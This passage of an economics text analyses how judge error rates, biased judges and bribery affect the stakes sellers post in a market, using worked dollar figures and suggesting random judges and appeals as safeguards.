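With the earlier figures and a 5 percent error rate, the minimum stake rises from $10,500 to about $11,330. The effect on honest actors is more serious, because they lose an average of 5 percent of $13,330, or about $670 per deal, to wrongful forfeiture. An honest actor who expected to earn $500 from the deal would refuse it, but someone who planned to cheat might be less discouraged, for example if he thought he could hide the evidence. A market with careless judges could therefore lose many of its honest sellers while some dishonest ones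 remain.

A judge may also have a reason to decide wrongly. An employer who keeps the bonds of dismissed workers can profit by dismissing an honest one just before retirement. Giving forfeited stakes to a charity would remove that motive but leave the victim without compensation. Guilty actors may also bribe the judge. Someone about to lose a $10,500 stake and $2,000 of future business would pay up to $12,500 for a false acquittal, so a larger stake makes a larger bribe worthwhile. A market can make bribery harder by choosing several judges at random and allowing appeals, but few disputes over a $20 order would justify the expense.
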